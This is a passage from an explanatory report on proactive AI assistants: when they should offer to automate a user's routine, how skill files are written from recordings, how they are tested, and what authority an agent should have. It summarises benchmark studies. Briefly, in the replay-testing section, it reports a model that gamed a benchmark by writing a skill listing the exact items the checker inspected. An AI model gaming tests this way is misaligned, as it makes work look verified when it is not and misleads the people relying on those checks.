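GPT-5.2 found 83% of the tasks, but only 32% of its suggestions were right. People who took the same test found 90% of the tasks, and 99% of their suggestions were right. The researchers also scored how well each model avoided making suggestions in sequences where there was nothing to do. GPT-5.2's score works out to about eight suggestions per sequence, compared with about one for every 25 sequences for people.

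Chai and colleagues then gave the models a memory that kept track of unfinished tasks and deleted abandoned ones. This raised GPT-5.2's precision to 51% and reduced its needless suggestions to between two and three per sequence. When the researchers also removed irrelevant screens from the sequences with tasks, its precision rose to 92%. GPT-5.2 was therefore good at inferring what someone wanted from relevant activity, but it often inferred a goal from aimless activity too.

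Newer models may be better at this. The people also had an advantage, because they took 15 to 20 times as long as the models and the correct answers came from other people's judgements.

### Offers that come too early

An assistant can also make a good offer before the user knows enough to accept it. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment*, Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this with a simulated phone. GPT-5 mini played the user, who had to open apps and move from screen to screen as a person would. The assistant could see the user's actions and read information in any app, but could not change anything until the user accepted its offer.

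The researchers tested seven models on 143 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made a proposal on 13% of its turns, and the simulated user accepted 78% of those proposals. GPT-5 made a proposal on 28% of its turns, and the user accepted 70%. Claude completed 42% of the tasks and GPT-5 completed 37%, so GPT-5's extra proposals didn't lead to more finished work. These models are now more than a year old, and current ones may do better.

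Sometimes the simulated user looked for more information before accepting or rejecting a proposal. This could happen when the assistant had read a whole email but the user had seen only a shortened notification. Nathani and colleagues treat these proposals as premature. Premature proposals made up between 15% and 23% of proposals from the four larger models, and 75% of those from the small model Gemma 3 4B.

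Waiting until the user has seen what the assistant has seen would avoid much of this. If Marta's out-of-office reply arrives while Dana is working on the spreadsheet, an immediate offer to write to a stand-in would confuse Dana, but the same offer would be useful after she has read the reply.

### Whether timing needs a language model

An assistant that watches for opportunities has to decide very often whether to make an offer. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, mention a desktop assistant that checks every 15 seconds by default, or 1,920 times in an eight-hour day. If 1% of those checks led to an unwanted offer, the user would get about 19 a day.

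Running a language model for each check is also slow and expensive. Liu and colleagues replaced it with a much smaller model that represents activity as a graph, in which each event connects to the files, apps and web pages involved. If Dana opens the same spreadsheet several times, all those events connect to one point in the graph. The model uses these connections to decide whether to make an offer and which items are relevant. If it decides to make an offer, a language model writes it.

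The researchers compared the graph model with eight other methods using AUC, the chance that a method scores a moment that called for an offer above one that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5. The graph model scored 0.74, and the best language model scored 0.67. On the harder test of recognising moments when any offer would be wrong, they scored 0.64 and 0.60.

The graph model took 11 milliseconds per event on a server, compared with 40 for the fastest language model, and it also ran quickly on a laptop. However, the language models in this comparison were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. A leading model might be better at deciding when to make an offer, but it would cost much more to run.

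Adding the graph model improved F1 by an average of 16.7 percentage points across the 14 language models that wrote the suggestions. Better timing accounted for only a small part of the gain. When the researchers kept the list of relevant items but had the models make a suggestion at every event, F1 fell by 3.2 points. When they kept the timing but replaced the relevant items with random ones, it fell by 8.6 points.

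These results suggest that deciding when to make an offer doesn't require a large language model, but also that none of the methods did it very well. For a known routine, a fixed rule might be enough. Simple rules did poorly in the study, but they had to work for every kind of activity. An assistant that has already found Dana's invoice job could wait until she sends the email before making its offer.

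### Labels from simulated users

Much of this evidence depends on models that simulate users. In OSWorld-Persona, Kimi K2.6 read a description of an invented person and decided what that person would want. Coco's score therefore measures how well it learned to predict Kimi's decisions. If those decisions don't reflect how people feel about interruptions, an assistant could score well by learning the same errors.

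Shao and colleagues' label checks may also have made the test easier. They kept a label only if Kimi gave the same answer three times, which probably removed many of the borderline moments that are hardest to judge in practice. People then reviewed the cases Kimi had labeled as ones where the user wanted help, but not the rest.

Nathani and colleagues told their simulated user to be strict about what it accepted, so the acceptance rates depend partly on that instruction. The ranking of the assistants stayed the same when a different model played the user, which makes the comparisons between assistants more reliable than the rates. But the simulated user doesn't get tired, and it doesn't reflect differences in how much people trust an assistant.

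The studies with real people avoid these problems but are small. Ten people used Coco, and 15 programmers used Kuo and colleagues' editor. Both studies tested help with work in progress. None of these studies tested the offer Dana would get, to automate a job that an assistant has seen her do over several weeks.

### When a dismissal means "not now"

Coco treats an ignored pop-up as a rejection, but Dana might have been on the phone when it appeared. If Coco learned that she didn't want help with invoices, it could stop offering help she would have liked.

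In Nathani and colleagues' simulation, the simulated user sometimes looked for more information about Claude's proposals instead of answering immediately. It later accepted 30% of these proposals and rejected only 5%. The simulation ended before the user had decided on the rest.

Whether a person accepts an offer depends heavily on what they are doing at the time. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, studied GitHub Copilot, which suggests code while a programmer types. In one part of the study, 21 programmers reviewed their sessions and labelled what they had been doing when each of 1,096 suggestions appeared. A model that used only the automatic log was 62% accurate at predicting whether they would accept a suggestion, and 84% accurate when it also used their labels.

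An assistant should therefore learn less from a dismissal at a busy time. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.6 that Dana wants the invoice job automated. If she does want it, she might still dismiss the offer 70% of the time while she is busy, but only 20% of the time when she isn't. If she doesn't want it, she always dismisses it. A dismissal while she is busy lowers the probability as follows:

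(0.6 × 0.7) ÷ (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 1) ≈ 0.51

A dismissal at a quiet time lowers it to about 0.23, and a second lowers it to about 0.06. With the values in Horvitz's rule above, the assistant could ask again after the first dismissal but should stop after the second.

It would be simpler to let Dana say what she means, with one button for "not now" and another for "don't suggest this again". The assistant could treat a pop-up she ignored as no evidence. Some people would still press whichever button removed the pop-up fastest, so the assistant should also limit how often it repeats an offer.

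### Accepted offers and useful ones

People don't always accept the offers that would help them most. Mozannar and colleagues wanted Copilot to show a suggestion only if it would save the programmer time. But they couldn't predict the time savings well enough, so they relied on the probability that the programmer would accept the suggestion.

Predicting whether a programmer will accept a suggestion worked well for deciding which suggestions to hide. One study used data from 535 programmers to estimate that Copilot could have hidden a quarter of its suggestions, and that the programmers would have rejected 95% of those. The method worked less well for choosing between suggestions, because it favoured incomplete pieces of code over complete ones. A short piece may be easier to accept, but it leaves more work for the programmer.

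An assistant that learned from acceptance could make the same mistake with Dana. Suppose she accepts 90% of its offers to total a column, and each accepted offer saves her 20 seconds. She would have only a 10% chance of accepting an offer to automate the whole job, but the automation would save her about seven hours in the first year. The small offer saves her 18 seconds on average and the large one more than 40 minutes, but an assistant that maximised acceptance would keep offering to total the column.

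Maximising the expected time saved would cause a different problem. If it takes Dana 30 seconds to read an offer that could save her seven hours, the offer is worth making even if the chance that she will use it is only about one in 850. An assistant that reasoned this way could make hundreds of useless offers and still expect to save her time, but she would switch it off long before then. The assistant therefore has to count the annoyance and loss of trust that an unwanted offer causes, as well as the seconds spent reading it. A daily limit on offers would also be a sensible precaution.

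Whether Dana still uses the automation after two or three months, and how often she has to correct it, are better signs of success than her first click. The click shows only that she is interested in the idea, and doesn't give the agent permission to email the client. But judging a weekly job this way takes months, so an assistant would still have to rely partly on quicker, less reliable signals.

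An offer can also have aims other than saving time. One participant in the Coco study was learning new material when Coco offered to write quiz questions about it. She liked the idea and used the quizzes repeatedly, and Coco became better at judging when to offer them. The quizzes may have taken her longer than reading a summary, but they helped her learn. Shao and colleagues argue that future tests should measure such benefits as well as whether people accept an offer.

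## Writing the skill and testing it

Suppose Dana accepts the offer to automate her invoice job. The assistant now has to write instructions that will still work next Monday, when the invoices and dates will be different and Marta may be away. Dana also needs to test the instructions before a client sees the results.

### What a skill file contains

Skills from several companies follow an open format, set out in Agent Skills' *Specification*. The format allows descriptions of up to 1,024 characters, compared with Anthropic's limit of 200. The instructions in the main file, SKILL.md, can have any layout, but the *Specification* recommends numbered steps, examples of inputs and outputs, and common exceptions. The skill's folder can also hold templates, such as a blank copy of Dana's spreadsheet.

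An agent loads a skill in three stages, so that a large collection of skills doesn't fill the model's context window, the text it can process at once. At the start of a session, the agent reads only each skill's name and description, which take up about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or part of one). Anthropic puts these names and descriptions in the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude receives before the user's first message. If a request seems to match a description, the agent reads that skill's whole SKILL.md file, which is ideally under 5,000 tokens. It opens the skill's other files only if it needs them.

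The description therefore has to include everything the agent needs to decide whether to use the skill. If the warning "only for this client" is in the instructions but not the description, the agent won't see it until it has already chosen the skill for some other client.

### Record & Replay

To record a skill with OpenAI's Record & Replay, Dana selects "Record a skill" in the Codex app and submits a suggested prompt. She can add an explanation of the job to the prompt, and OpenAI advises users to mention which inputs might vary, such as the dates. Codex asks for permission to record. Dana approves, does the job once, and stops the recording from the menu bar.

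Codex then drafts a skill that covers when to use it, what inputs it needs, what steps to follow and how to verify the result. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Record & Replay*, Dana can inspect and edit the draft or ask Codex to refine it. OpenAI recommends adding preferences and decision points at this stage that the recording doesn't make clear, which for Dana would include what to do about disputed invoices.

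The following Monday, she starts a new conversation, asks Codex to use the skill and gives it the new dates. Codex reads the skill and does the job with whatever tools are available. Despite the feature's name, it doesn't repeat her clicks, so it might get the invoices through a connected app even though Dana used the website. That may be faster, but Codex could miss a notice on the website that Dana would have seen.

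The feature now works in ChatGPT Work as well as Codex (Tom's Guide, *ChatGPT can learn your repetitive tasks by watching you*). It writes skills in the open format, so Claude Code and Gemini CLI can read them too (Vaughan, 2026, *Record and Replay*).

### Teach Claude a skill

Anthropic's version, listed on its help page as "Record a skill", runs in Cowork, the part of Claude's Mac app for handing over longer tasks. Dana first gives Claude permission to track her mouse and keyboard and record her screen, and closes anything she doesn't want recorded. While she works, a bar on the screen shows how many steps Claude has captured. Claude receives the video, her clicks and typing, and her voice if she leaves the microphone on.

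Recording stops at the time limit of about ten minutes, and Claude receives whatever was captured by then. Dana's job takes 12 minutes, so the recording might end just before she sends the email. She would have to prepare some of the work beforehand or record the job in two parts.

If the recording overlaps with a skill Dana already has, Claude proposes changes to that skill instead of a new one. This would be useful if she recorded a Monday when Marta was away, because Claude could add Marta's absence as an exception. But Claude could also replace Marta with the stand-in, so Dana should read the new text before she clicks "Update".

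Anthropic keeps a set of screenshots with the Cowork task, but not the video or audio. Dana can remove the screenshots by deleting the task.

### Fixed details, variable details and missing conditions

The hardest part of writing a skill from examples is deciding what each detail stands for. If Dana addresses an email to Marta, she might be following the rule "write to Marta", "write to the client's finance contact" or "reply to whoever wrote last". The assistant can't tell which from one recording, or even from ten ordinary Mondays if all three rules lead to Marta every time. The Monday with the stand-in rules out the first rule. Varied examples are therefore more useful than a larger number of identical ones.

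| Detail | What the 12 Mondays contain | What the skill should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice dates | A new range each week, from the previous Monday to Sunday | A rule for working out the range |
| Spreadsheet | The same file every week | The file's location |
| Recipient | Marta 11 times and a stand-in once | The client's current finance contact, with a check |
| Invoices left out | One, for a reason that isn't in the record | A question for Dana |
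| Refunds to the client | None | An instruction to stop and ask |

The date range is also ambiguous. "The previous Monday to Sunday" and "the last seven days" give the same invoices whenever Dana does the job on a Monday. If a public holiday delayed the job until Tuesday, the second rule would miss one day of invoices and include a day from the new week. All 12 examples fit both rules, so the assistant can only choose correctly by asking her or by making a sensible guess about how weekly reports work.

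The last row of the table is the hardest, because an assistant can't list every condition it hasn't seen. A general instruction to stop if something looks unusual helps only if the agent recognises that it is unusual. Dana could probably name several missing conditions in a minute if the assistant asked, "What would make you do this differently?"

The layout of the steps may matter too. Xing, Lin and Lieberman (2026), in *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?*, gave Claude Sonnet 4 the steps of a demonstration in several formats and asked it to edit slides. It succeeded on 33 of 43 vaguely worded tasks without a demonstration, 37 with a plain list of steps, and 39 with the steps grouped under headings such as "Open text box tool". Marking which values could change made no measurable difference. On precisely worded tasks, demonstrations didn't help.

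Headings are simple to add and help Dana read a skill, but a difference of two tasks could easily be chance. Each demonstration also showed the task that Claude then had to do, so the study didn't test whether Claude could adapt the steps to a new case.

### Three skills for Dana

An assistant could write Dana's skill too narrowly, too broadly or about right. In these examples, her client is an invented company called Norwood. The first version copies details from last week:

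```
name: invoice-email
description: Emails the invoice totals to Marta.

1. Export the invoices dated 23 to 29 November 2026.
2. Put them in the spreadsheet. Check that the total is £4,310.
3. Email the spreadsheet to Marta.
```

If the agent followed this on 7 December, it would export the same invoices again. The total would be £4,310, so the check would pass, and Marta would receive a second copy of the old spreadsheet. A capable model might detect that the dates are old, but Dana shouldn't have to rely on that.

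The second version removes too much:

```
name: client-invoices
description: Handles invoices and emails to clients.

1. Export the latest invoices.
2. Add them up in a spreadsheet.
3. Email the totals to the client.
```

The description matches almost any request to email a client. If Dana asked for help writing to another customer about a late delivery, the agent might load this skill and attach invoice totals. "The latest invoices" could also cover several clients, so Norwood might receive another client's figures.

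The third version keeps the purpose fixed and lets the weekly details change:

```
name: norwood-weekly-totals
description: Prepares Norwood's invoice totals for last week.
  Use when Dana asks for them. Not for other clients.

1. Export Norwood's invoices for the previous Monday to Sunday.
2. Look for disputes about them in Dana's email.
3. Show Dana the invoices and any disputes. Ask which invoices
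   to leave out, and wait for her answer.
4. Put the rest in the weekly spreadsheet. Check that the total
   equals the export total minus the invoices left out.
5. Find Norwood's current finance contact, usually Marta. If the
   address is new or the contact is away, ask Dana whom to use.
6. Draft an email with the spreadsheet attached. Show Dana the
   recipient, dates and total. Do not send it.

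If a week doesn't fit these steps, stop and explain why.
```

The agent asks the question in step 3 because Dana may have heard about a dispute by telephone. But on most Mondays her answer will be "none", and she may start to give it without looking. If the agent asked only when it found a dispute in her email, it would avoid this problem but miss every dispute she heard about some other way. A reasonable compromise is to keep the question and list the largest or most unusual invoices first, so that she can answer quickly.

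### SkillsBench

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether skills help agents. The current version has 87 tasks from eight fields, including office work, finance and software. An agent attempts each task with and without skills written by people, and a program checks the result. The researchers tested 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, with three attempts per task.

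Skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. On the 14 office tasks, the average rose from 40.5% to 53.0%.

These gains are probably larger than most users would get. Li and colleagues chose skills they had scored in the top quarter for quality, and rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Even so, skills lowered the average success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. Some skills prescribed a complicated method when a simple one would have worked, or led the model to abandon a better approach of its own.

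Shorter skills tended to help more. Tasks with short or medium-length skills improved by 19 to 21.5 points, while those with the longest skills improved by 0.7 points. Only five tasks were in the longest group, and they may have differed in other ways. Still, the result gives Dana little reason to accept a ten-page skill for a 12-minute job.

The results were much worse when models wrote the skills themselves. For each of three combinations, the researchers had a model read the task and write a skill without solving the task, then had a fresh session try to solve it with that skill. Success rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skill. With the human-written skills, the same combinations gained 18.2 to 24.8 points.

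Li and colleagues examined 12 of the attempts to find out why. Often the agent never opened the skill. In one attempt, writing the skill left no time for the task. In another, the skill included a program for measuring vital signs by radar, but its limits were too loose to catch implausible results. Because the researchers picked cases with extreme differences, the audit doesn't show how common each problem is.

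This experiment is often relevant to assistants that write skills, but its models wrote their skills from a description of the task, without a record of anyone doing it. The skills could therefore add little to the information the models already had. A record of Dana's Mondays contains details no model could have in advance, such as which spreadsheet she uses and who receives it.

Human-written skills still help newer models. On Vals AI's *SkillsBench* (2026) leaderboard, updated on 19 November, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 65.9% with skills, 21 points more than without them. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 61.6% with skills. The leaderboard didn't include any GPT-6 models.

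Both sets of results come from agents that had suitable skills for each task and no memory of earlier work. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that a real agent has to choose from whatever skills the user has installed, and often has memories too. That project has designed a test of these conditions but hasn't yet published results. Dana's skill might work well alone but do worse once she has 40 others with similar descriptions.

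### Skills from demonstrations

*Work2Skill* (2026) tested skills written from recordings of people, which is closer to what OpenAI and Anthropic offer. The researchers recorded 350 computer tasks, including 64 office and everyday tasks such as booking a restaurant or preparing a tax return. Each recording included the video, the clicks and typing, and the names of the buttons when the software supplied them. A model could go back to any part of the recording while it wrote the skill.

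On the 64 tasks, GPT-5.5 fully completed 23% without a skill and 48% with one. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 42% to 50%. The researchers then changed details of each task, such as the destination and date of a flight, and reused the original skills. On the changed tasks, GPT-5.5 completed 37.5% without the skills and 47% with them, while Claude went from 45% to 55%. Each model completed six more of the 64 changed tasks with the skills than without them.

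So a skill learned from a single demonstration can carry over to a new case in the same app. However, about half the tasks still failed, and the new requests stated the details that had changed. The tasks did not require inferring unstated changes, such as a dispute or a contact being on leave.

How a model turns a recording into instructions also matters. The researchers gave the same recordings to an adapted version of *ShowUI-Aloha* (2026), an earlier system that learns from demonstrations. Claude completed 34% of the original tasks with the instructions ShowUI-Aloha wrote, which was fewer than with no instructions, but only by five tasks.

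When the researchers removed the images, the button names or the keystroke log from the recording, the success rate of the skills GPT-5.5 wrote fell by 14 to 22 points. Computer History keeps no images and soon deletes its events, so a skill written from its summaries may be worse than one written from a deliberate recording. An assistant could instead use the summaries to find Dana's routine and then ask her to record it once.

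### Skills from an agent's own runs

An agent can also write a skill after doing a job itself. In *EvoClawBench* (Peng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), agents attempted about 100 tasks, wrote skills from those attempts, and started again in a clean workspace. The results were mixed. With one agent program, MiniMax-M2.7's score rose from 91.0% to 94.5%, GPT-5.4's stayed at about 96%, and Qwen3.6-Plus's fell from 56.5% to 54.3%.

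DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 78% to 1%, but it hadn't produced any skills, so the cause was probably a breakdown in the process rather than bad instructions. For three of the models, doing the task, writing the skill and doing the task again used three to four times as many tokens as doing the task once. That would be worthwhile only if the agent reused the skill many times. Peng and colleagues ran each test once, so small differences may not mean much.

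Revising a skill after it fails seems to work better than relying on one written in advance. *Evolve Where It Matters* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 87 SkillsBench tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 39 without a skill, 35 with one it had written in advance, and 59 when it could revise the skill up to five times after failed attempts.

Their method labels each instruction in the skill as followed, not followed, or irrelevant to that attempt. In one example, a skill required a total in dollars, but the agent saw that every order was in euros and decided no conversion was necessary. The instruction was correct, so the revision stated that it applied even when all the orders shared a currency. If the agent wrote to Marta while she was away, Dana would need the same information to decide whether to add a check the skill lacked or reword one the agent had ignored.

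Some of the improvement came from more attempts. GPT-5.5 solved 48 tasks at least once when the researchers ran its original skills five more times without changing them. They also revised and tested the skills on the same tasks, and the agent got a pass-or-fail result from a program after each attempt. Dana's job has no such program, so if the agent includes a disputed invoice, a person will have to notice the mistake.

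### Replaying past weeks

Anthropic's advice on testing mainly covers whether Claude loads the skill when it should. Users try several requests that should trigger the skill, then read Claude's thinking to confirm that it loaded. Dana should also try requests that shouldn't trigger it, such as one to email another client, but neither check shows whether the totals are right.

To test the skill, the assistant can replay Mondays that it didn't use to write it. It could learn from the first eight and hold back the last four. For each held-back Monday, it would give the agent the information that was available that morning, let the agent prepare a spreadsheet and an email, and compare them with what Dana sent. The invoices, total and recipient should match, but the clicks can differ because there may be several good ways to get the same result.

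Holding back the four most recent weeks is better than choosing four at random, because Dana will use the skill on weeks later than the ones it was written from. Those four also happen to include the ninth Monday, when she wrote to the stand-in. A random choice would have a 42% chance of missing both of her exceptions.

The agent must not have access to the answers. In SkillsBench, one model wrote its skill in the same workspace that the checking program would later inspect, and the skill listed the exact items the program checked. It passed, but would have been little use for anything else. Dana's assistant would have a similar advantage if its memory contained the emails from the four test weeks.

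Recreating an old Monday is hard because some of the information has changed since then. Clients may have paid some invoices, Dana may have edited the spreadsheet, and Marta's out-of-office notice has disappeared. Dana's sent emails contain the right answers, but somebody has to reconstruct what the agent should see before it answers.

Dana has to judge each mismatch herself, because the agent may be right. She may have made a mistake that week, or ticked an approval box she should have left to someone else.

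The agent should replay each week several times. It may not do the same thing twice, so a single pass is weak evidence that a skill works, even for that one task. Tan and colleagues took 52 tasks that GPT-5.5's original skills had failed and ran the same skills again, and on average seven tasks passed. An earlier revision method had apparently fixed 17 of the 52, but when the researchers reran the tasks each method had apparently fixed, only 41% passed on average for the earlier method, compared with 86% for the new one.

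### Drafting without sending

Replays can't test this week's website, login or client, so the next stage is to run the skill on real Mondays but stop before the email goes out. The skill's instruction not to send is useful, but removing the agent's ability to send during the test is safer because the agent might overlook the instruction.

For the first few weeks, Dana would learn more by doing the job herself before looking at the agent's draft than by just reading and correcting it. When a draft looks finished, it is easy to approve it without checking every figure. If her version and the agent's differ, she has found either a fault in the skill or a mistake of her own. This takes her longer than doing the job without an agent, so the automation has to save more time later to make up for the longer set-up.

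The assistant should record what she changes. If she corrects the recipient, the skill may need a better check. If she rewrites the greeting every week, it may need an example of how she writes to Marta. The assistant should replay the old weeks after each change to the skill, because a new instruction for one exception can break the ordinary case.

### What twelve clean runs prove

Suppose the agent drafts the email correctly on 12 Mondays in a row. The natural conclusion is that the skill works, but its failure rate could still be quite high. If an agent fails with probability p each time, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still consistent with those runs at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

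(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 12 runs, p is about 0.22, which means an agent that fails on 22% of Mondays would still have a 5% chance of getting through 12 without a mistake. The tested agent's real failure rate may be much lower, but 12 runs aren't enough to show that.

| Clean runs in a row | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Time at one run a week |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 4 weeks |
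| 12 | 22% | 12 weeks |
| 59 | 5% | Just over a year |
| 299 | 1% | Nearly six years |

Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 clean runs. If one run fails, the total needed rises to 473, which would take about nine years at one run every Monday. By then, Dana would probably have a different client, and the model would certainly have changed.

The figure for unusual weeks is worse. About one Monday in six is unusual, so 12 runs would include about two. If the agent handled both correctly, its failure rate on unusual weeks could still be as high as 78%. There is also an 11% chance that 12 runs would include no unusual weeks, in which case Dana could see a perfect record even if the agent always failed on them.

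Replaying the same four Mondays 75 times would give 300 runs, but they would show only how consistently the agent handles those four weeks, not how well the skill works in a week that is different from all of them.

### Tests that don't take years

The most useful substitute is a set of made-up Mondays, each with one deliberate difficulty. The assistant could start from an ordinary week and add a disputed invoice, put Marta on leave, give the client two contacts called Anna, rename the "Export" button, or remove all the invoices. The correct response is known in each case, and the agent can work through dozens of cases in a day on copies of the files.

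These tests show whether the skill can handle particular problems. They don't measure how often it will fail on real Mondays, because nobody knows how often each problem will occur or which problems the tests leave out. Passing tests on 299 invented weeks doesn't show that the agent will fail on fewer than 1% of real ones.

Dana can make the list more complete by going through the skill and testing every instruction that depends on a condition. Many of these don't apply in an ordinary week. Tan, Huang and Sun (2026), in *Skill Coverage*, found that attempts at the SkillsBench tasks tested only 39% to 46% of the skills' instructions on average. In Dana's skill, the instruction about a new address wouldn't apply in a week when Marta was at her desk. If all the test weeks were like that, the agent could pass every one without showing whether it would follow the instruction.

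An assistant could also try a skill in the real software while writing it. Work2Skill's model never ran the skills it wrote. *TutorialGUI* (2026), however, describes a system that takes steps from software tutorials, carries them out and checks that they have the intended effect. This can catch a missing click or a button in the wrong place. For Dana's job, the system would need a test account so that trying the last step didn't email Marta.

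Ordinary code protects against mistakes that a clear rule can catch better than any number of trial runs. A short program can add up the invoices, check the dates, compare the recipient's address with an approved list, and block the email if something doesn't match. It runs these checks every week, including weeks unlike any in the tests, so Dana doesn't need 299 error-free Mondays before relying on it for those errors. But it can't detect a promise she made by phone to leave out an invoice.

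## Setting what the automation may do without asking

Even when a skill passes every test, the user still has to decide whether the agent may email the client without asking. Dana has sent the invoice totals on 12 Mondays in a row, so the assistant can be almost certain that she will want to send them next Monday, but it doesn't yet have her permission to send them for her.

### Habit and permission

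A person's habit is evidence of what they want, but it doesn't show that they have decided to let someone else act for them. If a woman buys her friend lunch every Friday, the friend can reasonably expect lunch this Friday, but he still needs her permission to take the money out of her purse.

Dana decided separately to send each of her 12 emails, and on two of the Mondays she considered the circumstances and did something different. An agent that sent the email would make that decision for her. Nobody has asked her whether she wants to give it up, so nothing in the record shows that she does.

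More data wouldn't settle whether the assistant may act without asking. A record of 40 Mondays would improve the prediction, but it would still show only that Dana decided for herself each time. The rule for choosing whether to act, ask or stay silent doesn't settle it either, because it depends only on an estimate of whether acting would turn out well.

Dana can also restrict a permission to one client, attach conditions to it or withdraw it, none of which she can do with a prediction. But she can't give the agent more authority than she has. Her company requires a second person to approve the totals, so the agent shouldn't tick the approval box even if she tells it to.

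### The comparison with a human assistant

One objection to making the automation ask first is that good human assistants don't wait for permission. Suppose Priya has been Dana's assistant for three months. One Monday Dana is stuck on a train while the client waits for the totals, and Priya sends them without asking. Dana would probably thank her. If Priya asked before every small step, Dana might as well do the work herself.

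This shows that permission can be unspoken. Priya has it because the company hired her to help with this kind of work, and because Dana has been telling her for three months when she goes too far. A visitor who had only watched Dana send emails on the same 12 Mondays would not have permission to send the next one.

Giving Priya some freedom is also safer than giving it to an agent. She is accountable for her mistakes and could lose her job over a bad one. If an agent makes the mistake, Dana has to explain it to the client. Priya also knows things that never reach the computer. She may have overheard the phone call about the disputed invoice, or noticed that Dana sounded unsure about it.

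An agent can also make mistakes on a much larger scale. If Priya misjudges what Dana would want, one client gets one wrong email. If 100,000 people used the same model for a weekly email, and it wrongly assumed permission in one case in 1,000, it would send 100 unwanted emails a week. Priya is also easier to correct. Dana can tell her once what to change and why, and Priya will apply the correction to similar cases. An agent may need a change to its skill or its memory, and may then apply the correction too widely or not at all.

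Some of these differences could shrink as assistants improve. Even then, an assistant would gain very little by inferring permission for a weekly job, because Dana could answer in ten seconds if it asked her once, "May I send this every Monday if nothing unusual has happened?" The case for inferring permission is stronger in an emergency when nobody can reach her. For that situation, it is best for her to decide beforehand what the assistant should do if she doesn't answer.

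Dana's habits are still useful once the agent has permission. If she has told it to email Marta, it can take the greeting and file format from its record of her past emails. Her habits can also be a reason to do less than she allowed, such as stopping when the total is ten times the usual amount, but they shouldn't be a reason to do more. Even if Dana has emailed Marta many times, the agent needs Dana's agreement before it writes to Marta's stand-in.

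### The Model Spec and Claude's constitution

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage from the new version that is close to the distinction between habit and permission. GPT may point out that a user could later regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its guess about the user's final choice as "a decision the user has already made".

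The update also adds a subsection on how past conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's understanding of what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In Mowshowitz's summary, GPT should adjust to such evidence without overgeneralising from it or letting it override the details of a request. If Dana asks for a PDF this week, the assistant should send a PDF, even though the record contains 12 spreadsheets.

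In a version that OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier, a rule for agents required the user and the assistant to share an understanding of which smaller goals the assistant could pursue, what side effects were acceptable, and when it had to stop and ask. In one example, a user asks the assistant to book a business trip to London. The assistant proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, and waits for the user to agree before booking anything. It must then stay within those limits unless the user approves a change, even if going outside them seems to be in the user's interest.

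That version also told the assistant to minimize side effects, especially irreversible ones, and to prefer actions it could easily undo itself. For example, if a user asked it to delete old promotional emails, it could suggest archiving them instead.

Mowshowitz compared the new version with the one it replaced and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The new version adds that GPT shouldn't get around a restriction by delegating the work or acting indirectly. For example, an agent that may not email a new address shouldn't share the spreadsheet with that address through a link. OpenAI also moved the rule on side effects from the "root" level, where nobody can override it, to the "user" level, where a user can override it with an explicit instruction. This may change little, because users could already agree to a wider scope.

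Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, Askell and Carlsmith compare Claude to an experienced professional whom people trust to work without a checklist. They think strict rules make most sense where mistakes are serious enough that predictability matters more than flexibility. They describe helpfulness as care for people's deeper interests and intentions, and reject "naive instruction-following".

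On its own, that idea of helpfulness could justify sending Dana's email, since she wants the client to have it. But Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to stay within what people have authorised, and to be particularly careful before a destructive action, when stopping to confirm is most likely to be worth the delay.

OpenAI has defended explicit rules. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that intelligence alone doesn't tell a model which trade-offs to make, and that ambiguity does more harm as agents become more capable. The October update, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, brings the two companies somewhat closer. In it, OpenAI says it wants models to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

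For a job like Dana's, an explicit scope is more useful than a general instruction to use judgement, because she can read it beforehand and later check whether the agent kept to it. The agent still needs judgement for anything the scope leaves out. But neither document guarantees what a model will do. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. Anthropic says much the same about Claude. A product therefore needs limits that hold even when the model makes a mistake.

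### Levels of authority

Dana can give an agent one of five levels of authority over a step:

1. Suggest. The agent proposes something, and Dana does it herself.
2. Draft. The agent prepares the work, and Dana edits it and uses it if she wants to.
3. Act after confirmation. The agent is ready to act, but waits for Dana to say yes.
4. Act and report. The agent acts and then tells her what it did.
5. Act silently. The agent acts and leaves only an entry in a log.

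The right level of autonomy for a step depends on whether the user can undo it, whom it affects, and how much harm a mistake would do. Different steps of the same job therefore need different levels.

| Step | Can Dana undo it? | Whom it affects | Harm if wrong | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export the invoices | There is nothing to undo | Dana | She exports them again | Act silently |
| Fill in the spreadsheet | Yes, from a saved copy | Dana and her colleagues | A few minutes of corrections | Act and report |
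| Leave out an invoice | Yes, until the email goes | The client and Dana's company | The client gets a wrong total | Suggest |
| Write the email | Yes | Nobody yet | A few seconds of editing | Draft |
| Send it to Marta | No | The client | Up to three hours of work | Act after confirmation |
| Send it to a new address | No | The client | A stranger may see the client's figures | Suggest |
| Tick the approval box | Perhaps | Dana's company | A mistake or fraud gets through | None |

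A single "Allow" button for the whole skill would let the agent send the email as freely as it exports the invoices. The assistant would do better to propose a table like this one and let Dana change it.

Whether Dana can undo a step matters most, but it isn't the only consideration. If the client could also open the weekly spreadsheet, the agent should ask before changing it. Dana could still correct a wrong figure in seconds, but the client might already have copied it.

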